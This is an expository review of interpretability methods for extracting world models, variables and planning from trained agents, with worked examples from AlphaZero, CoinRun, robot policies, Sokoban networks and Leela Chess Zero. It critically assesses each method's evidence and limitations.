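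*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they cannot fully observe, provided δ is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the investigator still defines the goals by the true states, and the agent can do as well as possible by placing the right bet and then moving at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world.

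These theorems show that we can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. They apply to any policy, including a lookup table that lists an action for every goal and history and does no other computation. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

### Extracting a world model from action values

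Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from more than choices. They use the agent's action values Q(s, a, g), the total reward it expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s. The agent computes these numbers internally, so the method needs some access to the agent. For accurate values,

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

where V is the value of continuing from s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. Investigators know everything here except P, and each goal gives them another equation for it. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at P and adjusts it until the two sides agree as closely as possible.

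Action values can reveal much more than choices. Suppose each goal is to be in a particular state, and the agent cares only about the next step, so that γ = 0. Then Q(s, a, g) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state g. The action values of the short-sighted agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem would therefore reveal the whole world model, although the agents' choices revealed nothing about it.

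The number of goals the method needs depends on the environment. If the environment has finitely many states and nothing in it is random, one goal is enough for almost any reward. An exception is a maze in which only the exit carries a reward, because states at the same distance from the exit then have the same values. In a random environment, the general result requires at least as many goals as states, though fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. The error in the recovered next-state probabilities shrinks with the error in the action values. In the simplest case, the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal and has one goal per state. If ε is the total error in its values across goals, the total error in the next-state probabilities is at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.04 for ε = 0.01.

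The method also worked with far fewer goals than the theory requires. In one test, the agent had learned to move the tip of a simulated arm to four positions. Its action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies inside this model. These policies were nearly optimal even at reaching a given joint speed, which had never been one of the agent's goals.

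They also extracted models from two agents that drove a simulated car up a hill, one trained on positions and the other on speeds. The models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they must share most of their errors. These shared errors may come from the agents or from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both.

In these tests, a separate algorithm did the planning. The agent itself might use only its action values. If so, the world model exists only as the solution to the investigators' equations. The method does not cover agents without action values or environments that an agent can only partly observe, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large environments.

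### Fitting a readable model

Other methods summarise the agent's behaviour in terms people can read, without using rewards or transition probabilities over raw states. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) starts with predicates, which are descriptions that a person chooses, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is full". The predicates sort the raw states into a manageable number of situations, and the investigator counts which actions the agent takes in each situation and where those actions lead. If an agent in a cooking game went to the pot in 45 out of 50 visits to a situation, the graph gives that action a probability of 0.9. A program can use the graph to answer questions such as "When do you do this?" The investigator can also propose aims, such as delivering soup, and calculate how strongly the agent seems to intend each one at any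 moment.

*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes testing such a graph by letting it choose actions and comparing its performance with the original agent's. In cooperative games, explanations became less reliable when the predicates left out information needed to work with a human partner. A gap in performance is therefore a useful warning. Equal performance does not show that the graph captures the same processes as the agent, although Gimenez-Abalos argues that it does. In the earlier door example, a graph could match the agent's performance by using the light in place of the key.

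Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, instead search for general logical rules that account for recorded examples of an agent's actions. For the agent at the door, they might find "go if you have a key" and "go if the door is unlocked", which also shows how the two variables combine. They then measure how well the rules for each action match the agent's behaviour and how much each predicate contributes. They also compare the wording and meaning of different sets of rules to see how a policy changes during training or whether several agents are converging.

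A user has to supply the predicates, although Veronese and colleagues present these measures as independent of the user. Someone who supplied a predicate for the light but none for the key or the lock could get the misleading rule "go if the light is on".

Small recurrent networks, which don't need predicates, carry a few numbers from one choice to the next and update them after each outcome. Psychologists usually write such updates by hand. In a classical model of someone choosing between two slot machines, the estimated value of the chosen machine moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest payout. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025), networks with one to four units learned the update from the choices of individual animals and humans in six reward-learning tasks. They often predicted choices better than classical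 cognitive models did, and about as well as larger networks. Because the networks carry so few numbers, researchers can plot how each outcome changes a network's state and compare this with a handwritten model. The fit shows how few variables are enough to predict the choices, but the brain may use different ones.

### Same behaviour, different variables

A model can predict an agent's choices using variables the agent doesn't use, and the mismatch may appear only when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on ordinary patients. The paper constructs two internal models the system might have. In both, treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%, and the results vary with blood pressure in the same way.

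Suppose patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the first model, A now works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%. A system with the first model would choose A and a system with the second would choose B, but an observer could not work out which model a system has from any amount of data on ordinary patients.

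Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when observers can rule out a choice after a change like this. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the data. In the treatment example, observers can rule out neither choice, so they would have to watch the system treat patients on the second drug or examine its internal computation.

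## Recovering variables from a network's activations

Investigators who can inspect an agent's network can look for its variables in two main ways. They can choose a variable that people already have a name for, such as the position of a ball, and train a probe to read it from the activations. Or they can use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations and then work out what each pattern represents. The main algorithms for this are matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders.

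### Training and checking a probe

Investigators fit a probe to labelled activations, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did for a robot's progress. A simulator or another program usually supplies the labels. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes for numerical chess concepts by choosing weights w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

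where zₙ is the network's activations for the nth chess position, cₙ is the concept's correct value there, and N is the number of positions. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Each layer they probed has 16,384 activations, so without this penalty a probe could fit accidental patterns in its training positions, of which there were at most 100,000.

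A high probe score means little without several checks. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions, chose λ on one set of positions, and scored the probes on another. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, because a method that appeared to succeed at this would not be detecting concepts.

Their other baseline was a probe trained on the network's raw input, the board. The network computes its activations from the board, so it can make information about the position easier to extract but can't add any. If a probe does as well on the board as on the activations, its success reveals nothing about the network. Investigators also keep their probes simple, because a powerful enough probe could work out the concept from the board by itself.

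The label's format matters too. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes separate probes for the cosine and sine of an angle. A probe for the angle in degrees would have to treat 359° and 1° as far apart, although they point in almost the same direction.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so any human concepts in its network must have come from the game itself. AlphaZero uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations, but McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether the position contains a fork. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each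 of 20 layers and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

Many of the concepts became readable from AlphaZero's activations as it trained. After 64,000 of its million training steps, probes on the tenth layer and later predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. Their accuracy was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

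Different concepts were readable at different layers. Probes for checks and queen captures improved over the first few layers. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move improved through the whole network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. But in well-trained networks, the overall measure of threats and the difference in piece counts were easiest to read at an early layer and much harder to read later, so someone who examined only the last layer would have missed them. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

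A few concepts were hard to recover from any layer, and many of these involved pawns. Others, such as each player's piece count, could be recovered from the raw board, so their high scores did not show that the network had learned anything.

McGrath and colleagues examined when the concepts began to matter by predicting AlphaZero's evaluation of each position from a few Stockfish concepts. Material, the value of the pieces, began to contribute to the predictions at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not seen these results, compared games between successive versions. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

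A probe's errors can be informative. When a probe predicted Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations, its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because the engine's search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

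McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, so a probe may be reading a stand-in for the concept, like the light in the earlier door example. Testing this by changing the board is difficult because changing one chess concept often changes another. For example, moving a pinned queen to safety can expose its king to check.

### Chess concepts in unfamiliar positions

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether probes for human concepts still work when the starting position is unfamiliar. They studied an 18-layer transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces.

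The study covered six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). The ordinary chess positions came from a published test suite, and strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The study then tested whether three types of probe could use activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to distinguish positions that illustrate a concept from those that do not.

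Logistic regression probes were right 70% to 85% of the time at layers 2 and 5 but only 50% to 65% at layer 15. The most accurate type of probe used a small set of activations and reached 77% to 86% accuracy on ordinary chess, depending on the concept. When trained on ordinary chess and tested on Chess960, it reached 71% to 77%. The paper says accuracy fell by 10% to 20% on Chess960, but its detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all concepts and probes.

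Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The probe may have learned cues that accompany a concept only in ordinary chess, in which case its accuracy would fall on Chess960 even if the network represented the concept equally well in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did badly in many cases, but they had only 240 training positions. The decline in deeper layers resembles what McGrath and colleagues saw for threats, and they suggested that the network may no longer use the information at that depth. The main results also lack a baseline trained on the raw board, so we can't tell how much the network contributed to the early layers' high scores.

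The most flexible probe, a small neural network that read a whole layer at once, did worst, at 57% to 67% on ordinary chess. It had about 81,000 inputs and probably too few examples to learn from.

### Probing world models and language-model players

A raw-input baseline is especially useful for agents that see images. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on Atari games. IRIS converts each frame into 16 codes and uses a transformer to predict the next ones, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Linear probes trained on 10,000 frames gave these R² scores at each model's best layer:

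| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect probe scores for the paddle and the game score are uninformative, because a probe can read both from the pixels. Only the ball's position was easier to read from the models' activations than from the pixels. In IRIS, most of this improvement came from the component that converts images into codes. A probe on that component reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02.

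Linear probes can also miss a variable that is present. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a small neural network probe scored 0.91. Researchers therefore often train both types. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that neither type could recover a block's orientation well from any of three world models of a robot task. When both fail, the information is more likely to be missing, but a better probe might still find it.

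Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these variables. But pushing hard in almost any direction might have the same effect, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

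In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers changed a language model's internal estimate of its opponent's strategy in a game and checked whether the model's play shifted towards what would suit the new estimate. In repeated games, it did so in around 70% of 300 trials.

### Matrix factorisation and the CoinRun agent

A probe can find only variables that someone has thought to look for. In 2020, researchers took a different approach with an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent's network outputs an action and an estimate of the agent's chance of reaching the coin, discounted slightly for delay.

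The researchers chose a layer that computes 32 numbers for each location in the image. Recording these for a few thousand frames gives a large table A, with a row for each location in each frame and a column for each of the 32 numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table as a product

A ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

by making the total squared difference between A and WH as small as possible. Each row of H is a pattern, a particular mixture of the 32 numbers, and W records how strongly each pattern appears at each location. Since nothing is negative, patterns can only add together and never cancel out. The researchers chose how many patterns to look for and named each one by looking at the pieces of image where it was strongest.

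A pattern may be common in the activations but irrelevant to the agent's success. The researchers therefore got better results by factorising each activation's contribution to the agent's estimate of success. They calculated the contributions by raising all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and adding up each one's effect along the way. The contributions sum to the total change in the estimate. Some are negative, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts before factorising.

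Some of the resulting patterns responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Another responded both to the agent and to enemies moving right, so not every pattern matched a single kind of object. The patterns also helped explain mistakes, such as when the estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for one frame because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown background shape for a coin.

To test the buzzsaw pattern, the researchers edited the network to ignore it. If v is the pattern's direction, multiplying the next layer's weights by

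P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes anything along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In 10,000 levels, the share the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and the share it lost to enemies did not increase. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised losses to enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, though enemies can change direction. Both edits therefore had large and mostly specific effects.

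But the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw pattern. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent did. Without the edit and this comparison, it would have been easy to assume that the agent relied only on the buzzsaw pattern.

The researchers suspected that such patterns are interpretable only when an agent trains in varied enough surroundings. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels, and two of the researchers judged what share of the patterns in each network were interpretable. Their ratings ranged from 4% to 53% for networks trained on 100 levels and from 70% to 96% for those trained on 100,000. Agents trained on more levels also did better on new ones. The researchers still called their hypothesis "highly unproven".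 The ratings were also subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the patterns interpretable and the other only 8.75%.

### Sparse autoencoders

Networks can represent more quantities than a layer has activations, so factorising the layer into a few patterns may not recover them all. Each quantity is spread over many activations and shares them with other quantities, which researchers call superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which Munigety used on GPT-2 small, are designed to separate these quantities by learning more features than the layer has activations.

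Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the standard form. The input is a list of activations x. An encoder calculates a strength αᵢ ≥ 0 for each feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input by adding up the features' directions uᵢ in those proportions:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constant b to minimise

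‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so most strengths are exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The method uses no labels and produces a dictionary of unnamed directions and, for each input, a short list of the active ones. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a common variant to robot policies, keeping only the 64 strongest of 2,048 features for each input.

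The features then need names. Usually a person looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues replaced this step with a fixed rule for robot policies. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. They also required the feature to be active in a minimum share of the cases where the concept was true. They kept the name only if, on new episodes, the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active.

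On the policy OpenVLA, some names still held both for new starting positions and for a task that was new to the method. The same rule produced no names for individual neurons, random directions or the features of an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the network. Ahmed and colleagues then held features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 features named after movements, the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

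These results are more encouraging than earlier ones. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) found mostly memorised features in robot policies, tied to a few episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the earlier method, which averaged the activations for all parts of an image and instruction before training the autoencoder. Their own results show that some features are general, but not that most are. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also warns against assuming that a robot policy's features will separate cleanly. It scores the features against events in recordings of the robot's behaviour.

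An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well while discarding small details that matter to the agent's choice. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a game-playing agent and adds a term to the autoencoder's training objective that rewards keeping enough information to predict the agent's action preferences.

### Features in language-model agents

Several researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to language models that make decisions in games. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, had the small model Gemma-2B play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 2,339 were active somewhere in the instructions. Chojnacki steered the model with each of these 2,339 features, adding or subtracting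 the feature's direction, and recorded the model's choice after each of the 64 possible three-round histories.

One feature was active on text about sacrifice. Adding it brought the average probability of defection to 22%, and subtracting it brought the probability to 69%. This shows that the feature can change the model's choice, but not that the model normally uses the concept of sacrifice when it plays. Chojnacki found the feature by searching thousands of features for large effects. Features for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects, because those were the names of the two moves.

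Features can also predict a decision without affecting it. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had language models play a slot machine that returned, on average, 90% of each bet. In the two models whose activations they could record, sparse autoencoder features predicted how aggressively the model would bet, even after controlling for its balance and the round number. These features did not affect the bets, but adding a direction to the activations, calculated from the difference between high-bet and low-bet rounds, changed them, more clearly in Gemma-2-9B than in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

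Developers now use these features to investigate their own models. Anthropic tried them as a practical tool in its alignment assessment of its language model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview combined them with directions for emotions and a method that describes activations in text.

### Missing, split and mislabelled features

Some faults of sparse autoencoders follow from the training objective. Suppose a quantity has its own direction and appears with strength a. If the autoencoder gives it strength α, the loss is (a − α)² + λα, which is lowest at α = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a quantity of strength 1 is reconstructed as 0.8, and a quantity of strength 0.15 gets no feature. The absence of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the variable, and a weak signal can still matter to a decision. Lowering λ recovers weaker signals but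 leaves more features active at once, which makes each input harder to interpret.

The same objective can split a concept into narrower ones. Suppose a robot's activations contain "gripper closing" and "bowl" at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature for "gripper closing on bowl", pointing between them with strength √2, would reconstruct the activations equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, training therefore tends to produce combined features. A small dictionary might have one feature for closing the gripper where a larger one has separate features for closing it on a bowl, a cup and a lid. Someone who found only the bowl feature could wrongly conclude that the robot has no general representation of closing its gripper.

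The features a dictionary finds also depend partly on its random starting point. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two dictionaries for OpenVLA from different starting points, the dictionaries shared 81% to 83% of their named features. That is good agreement, but it covers only features that had already passed a demanding test.

A label based on a feature's strongest examples may miss its weaker activations. A feature may be most active when the gripper closes on a bowl but also weakly active in many unrelated scenes that the person choosing the label never sees. Even an accurate label may describe only when the feature is active, not what effect it has. The terms for these in the title of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) are "activation regime" and "causal axis".

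Ahmed and colleagues found a clear example in the robot policy π0.5. One feature was reliably active when the robot was about to move in a particular direction. Holding the feature at a high value reduced such moves from 36% of steps to 6%, while doing the same with random features resulted in 48%. A name based on that direction correctly predicts when the feature is active, but a report that the feature pushes the robot in that direction would have been wrong.

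Intervening through an autoencoder adds a further error, because its reconstruction is never perfect. *RAVEL* (2024) points out that converting activations into features and back is reversible only if the reconstruction error is zero. Replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction may therefore change the network's behaviour before anyone edits a feature.

### What each approach leaves out

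On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues' linear probes could read every concept on their list, including those for which the autoencoder had no matching feature. The probes could do this both from the part of π0.5 that processes images and text and from the part that generates movements. If investigators know which variable they are looking for, a probe is therefore the better way to check whether it is present, although the policy may not use it.

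A probe for king safety would not have revealed AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, some of which researchers later extracted by other means and taught to grandmasters. An unsupervised method can reveal variables that nobody expected, but it produces a long list of directions that someone has to interpret. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that there are no known correct explanations to compare such interpretations with, so they call for better ways to test them.

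Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule makes the interpretations easier to test, but it brings back the main limitation of probes. Their failure monitor uses only features that match a concept on the list. If the policy has learned a useful variable that isn't listed, the monitor won't use it, even if the autoencoder finds it.

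## From variables to the deliberation that uses them

As the door example showed, we could list all of an agent's variables and still not know how the agent combines them. An agent that thinks several steps ahead also has to come up with possible plans, predict their outcomes, drop the ones that would fail and choose one. To explain its choice, investigators need to find these steps in the network as well as the variables.

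Two papers on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban come close to doing this. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent can make these predictions without a separate world model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) look for the parts of a conventional search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for which options to explore next, and a way to judge which plan is best.

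### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right around a grid of floor and walls and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one to the right requires standing on its left, and a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so researchers often use the game to test planning.

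Both papers study a network design called DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns from rewards alone and has no component built to predict the next state. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It also carries activations from one move to the next, so it can keep working on a plan.

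### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan as two variables for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". Suppose a box is in column 2 of a corridor and its target is in column 5. The agent will push the box right from columns 2, 3 and 4, and will enter each of those squares from the left. The values for all the squares together make up the plan.

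For each variable, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on only the 32 numbers a layer stores for one square, with labels taken from what the agent did in the rest of the level. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent apparently stores information about what will happen at each square in that square's own activations.

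The probes can also be used to follow a plan as it forms. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere. The agent formed plans even in levels where it was missing from the board, although some of these plans later faded.

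These examples come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the plans easy to see. For a broader test, they made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions improved over those ticks. Because the labels record what the agent eventually did, this shows that the agent was settling on a plan, but the plan could have been a bad one. DRC agents also solve more levels when they have extra time, which is stronger evidence that their plans improve. Bush and colleagues checked versions of their agent saved during training and found that the benefit of extra time appeared as the two variables became readable.

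To test whether the plan controls behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. In half of the levels the agent walked the route, and in the other half it pushed a box along it. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route to the activations at its start. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained, random probes.

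| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and on agent routes their success varied from one random probe to another, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long one. The box-route result in the third layer is the most convincing because random edits almost never worked there. The probes also showed the agent's plan switching to the long route after an edit, as we would expect if the edits work by changing the plan.

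### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues analysed another trained DRC network and found that they could read its plans without probes. For example, a single channel might be highly active at every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that they called path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight represent the agent's next action, eight mostly mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 are unlabelled because nobody could work out what they represent.

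To check that the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Group size could explain some of this difference, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. The test only partly supports their description of the unlabelled channels as "not very useful", because it removes a channel's memory but not what the channel computes from the current board.

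Because we know what each channel represents, we can also interpret the weights between channels. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a corridor and its target is in column 8, so the box needs a push to the right from each of columns 2 to 7. One set of weights detects boxes and targets and activates the "push right" channel at both ends of the path, in columns 2 and 7. Another set, the plan extension kernels, spreads this activation one square per update, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one update the path includes columns 3 and 6, and after two it includes columns 4 and 5, where the two halves meet. These weights encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The network has therefore learned part of a world model, although its designers didn't build in a component for one.

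Similar weights let a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These weights are weaker than the ones for going straight, so paths tend to turn only when blocked. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that stop paths from running through them.

The negative values also let the network abandon a bad path. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on. It hit a wall, turned and hit another wall, where the activation became strongly negative. The extension kernels, which had spread the positive value along the path, then spread the negative value back along it. This weakened the path at the junction until the other direction took over, and the new path connected with the one growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route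 straight through the wall.

They repeated this test on many moments, drawn from 512 levels, when part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9% for the short-term channels, which represent nearer moves. They think negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as helping the network choose between paths.

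That choice happens because the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so a small advantage for one direction soon suppresses the rest. The inhibition is slightly uneven, which breaks ties between equally good paths. In a level with two such paths, cutting the connections between two of these channels left both paths active.

The network usually takes the shorter of two paths, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations do not represent length. Paths grow by one square at a time, so a shorter path usually connects first, and its activation then suppresses the other. To separate speed from length, they started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares to fill on the longer path and two on the shorter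 one, it chose the shorter. The explanation "It went left because that way was shorter" would therefore predict most of the agent's choices correctly but be wrong about how it makes them.

### Testing and using the account

Once the network has a plan, four channels pick out the agent's next move, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the final layer reads it. Taufeeque and colleagues edited different groups of channels at 10,000 moments in the game, each time trying to change the agent's next action.

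| What they edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movements together | 88.1% |
| Box movements | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movements, using a probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores are weak evidence about planning, since those channels come just before the output. The agent-movement channels scored low partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also use channels that only correlate with the plan. Bush and colleagues' high success rates don't contradict the probes' weaker results here, because Bush and colleagues edited a whole route and gave the agent many moves to respond.

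The account has gaps that would matter to someone asking for an explanation. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, working on another, and then returning to the first, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when or how it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers could explain how the agent found a route for a box, but perhaps not why it started with that box.

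They also used their knowledge of the weights to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones a path's activation fades before the two halves meet. When they multiplied the weights that update the stored activations by 1.2, longer paths lasted, and the network solved a 40×40 level it had previously failed. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows that the network got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) A probe chose the moves because the original final layer fits only one board size.

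This is a practical success, but it supports the account less than it first appears to. If the path channels do the planning, strengthening only the weights between them should have been enough. Taufeeque and colleagues tried that, and it worked less well than strengthening the whole group of weights. The modified network also failed on even larger levels, because the activations faded again.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

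We can test whether this kind of analysis scales to a much larger network and a harder game. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that works like AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of its network with 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off the engine's search to find out whether the network looks ahead by itself.

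Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations for the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations for those moves' squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move, then kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

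They altered each board slightly so that the best move changed, then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the original. They measured the effect in log odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. At layer 10, copying the activations for the landing square of the third move (the player's second) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, the next most influential square lowered them by only 0.55.

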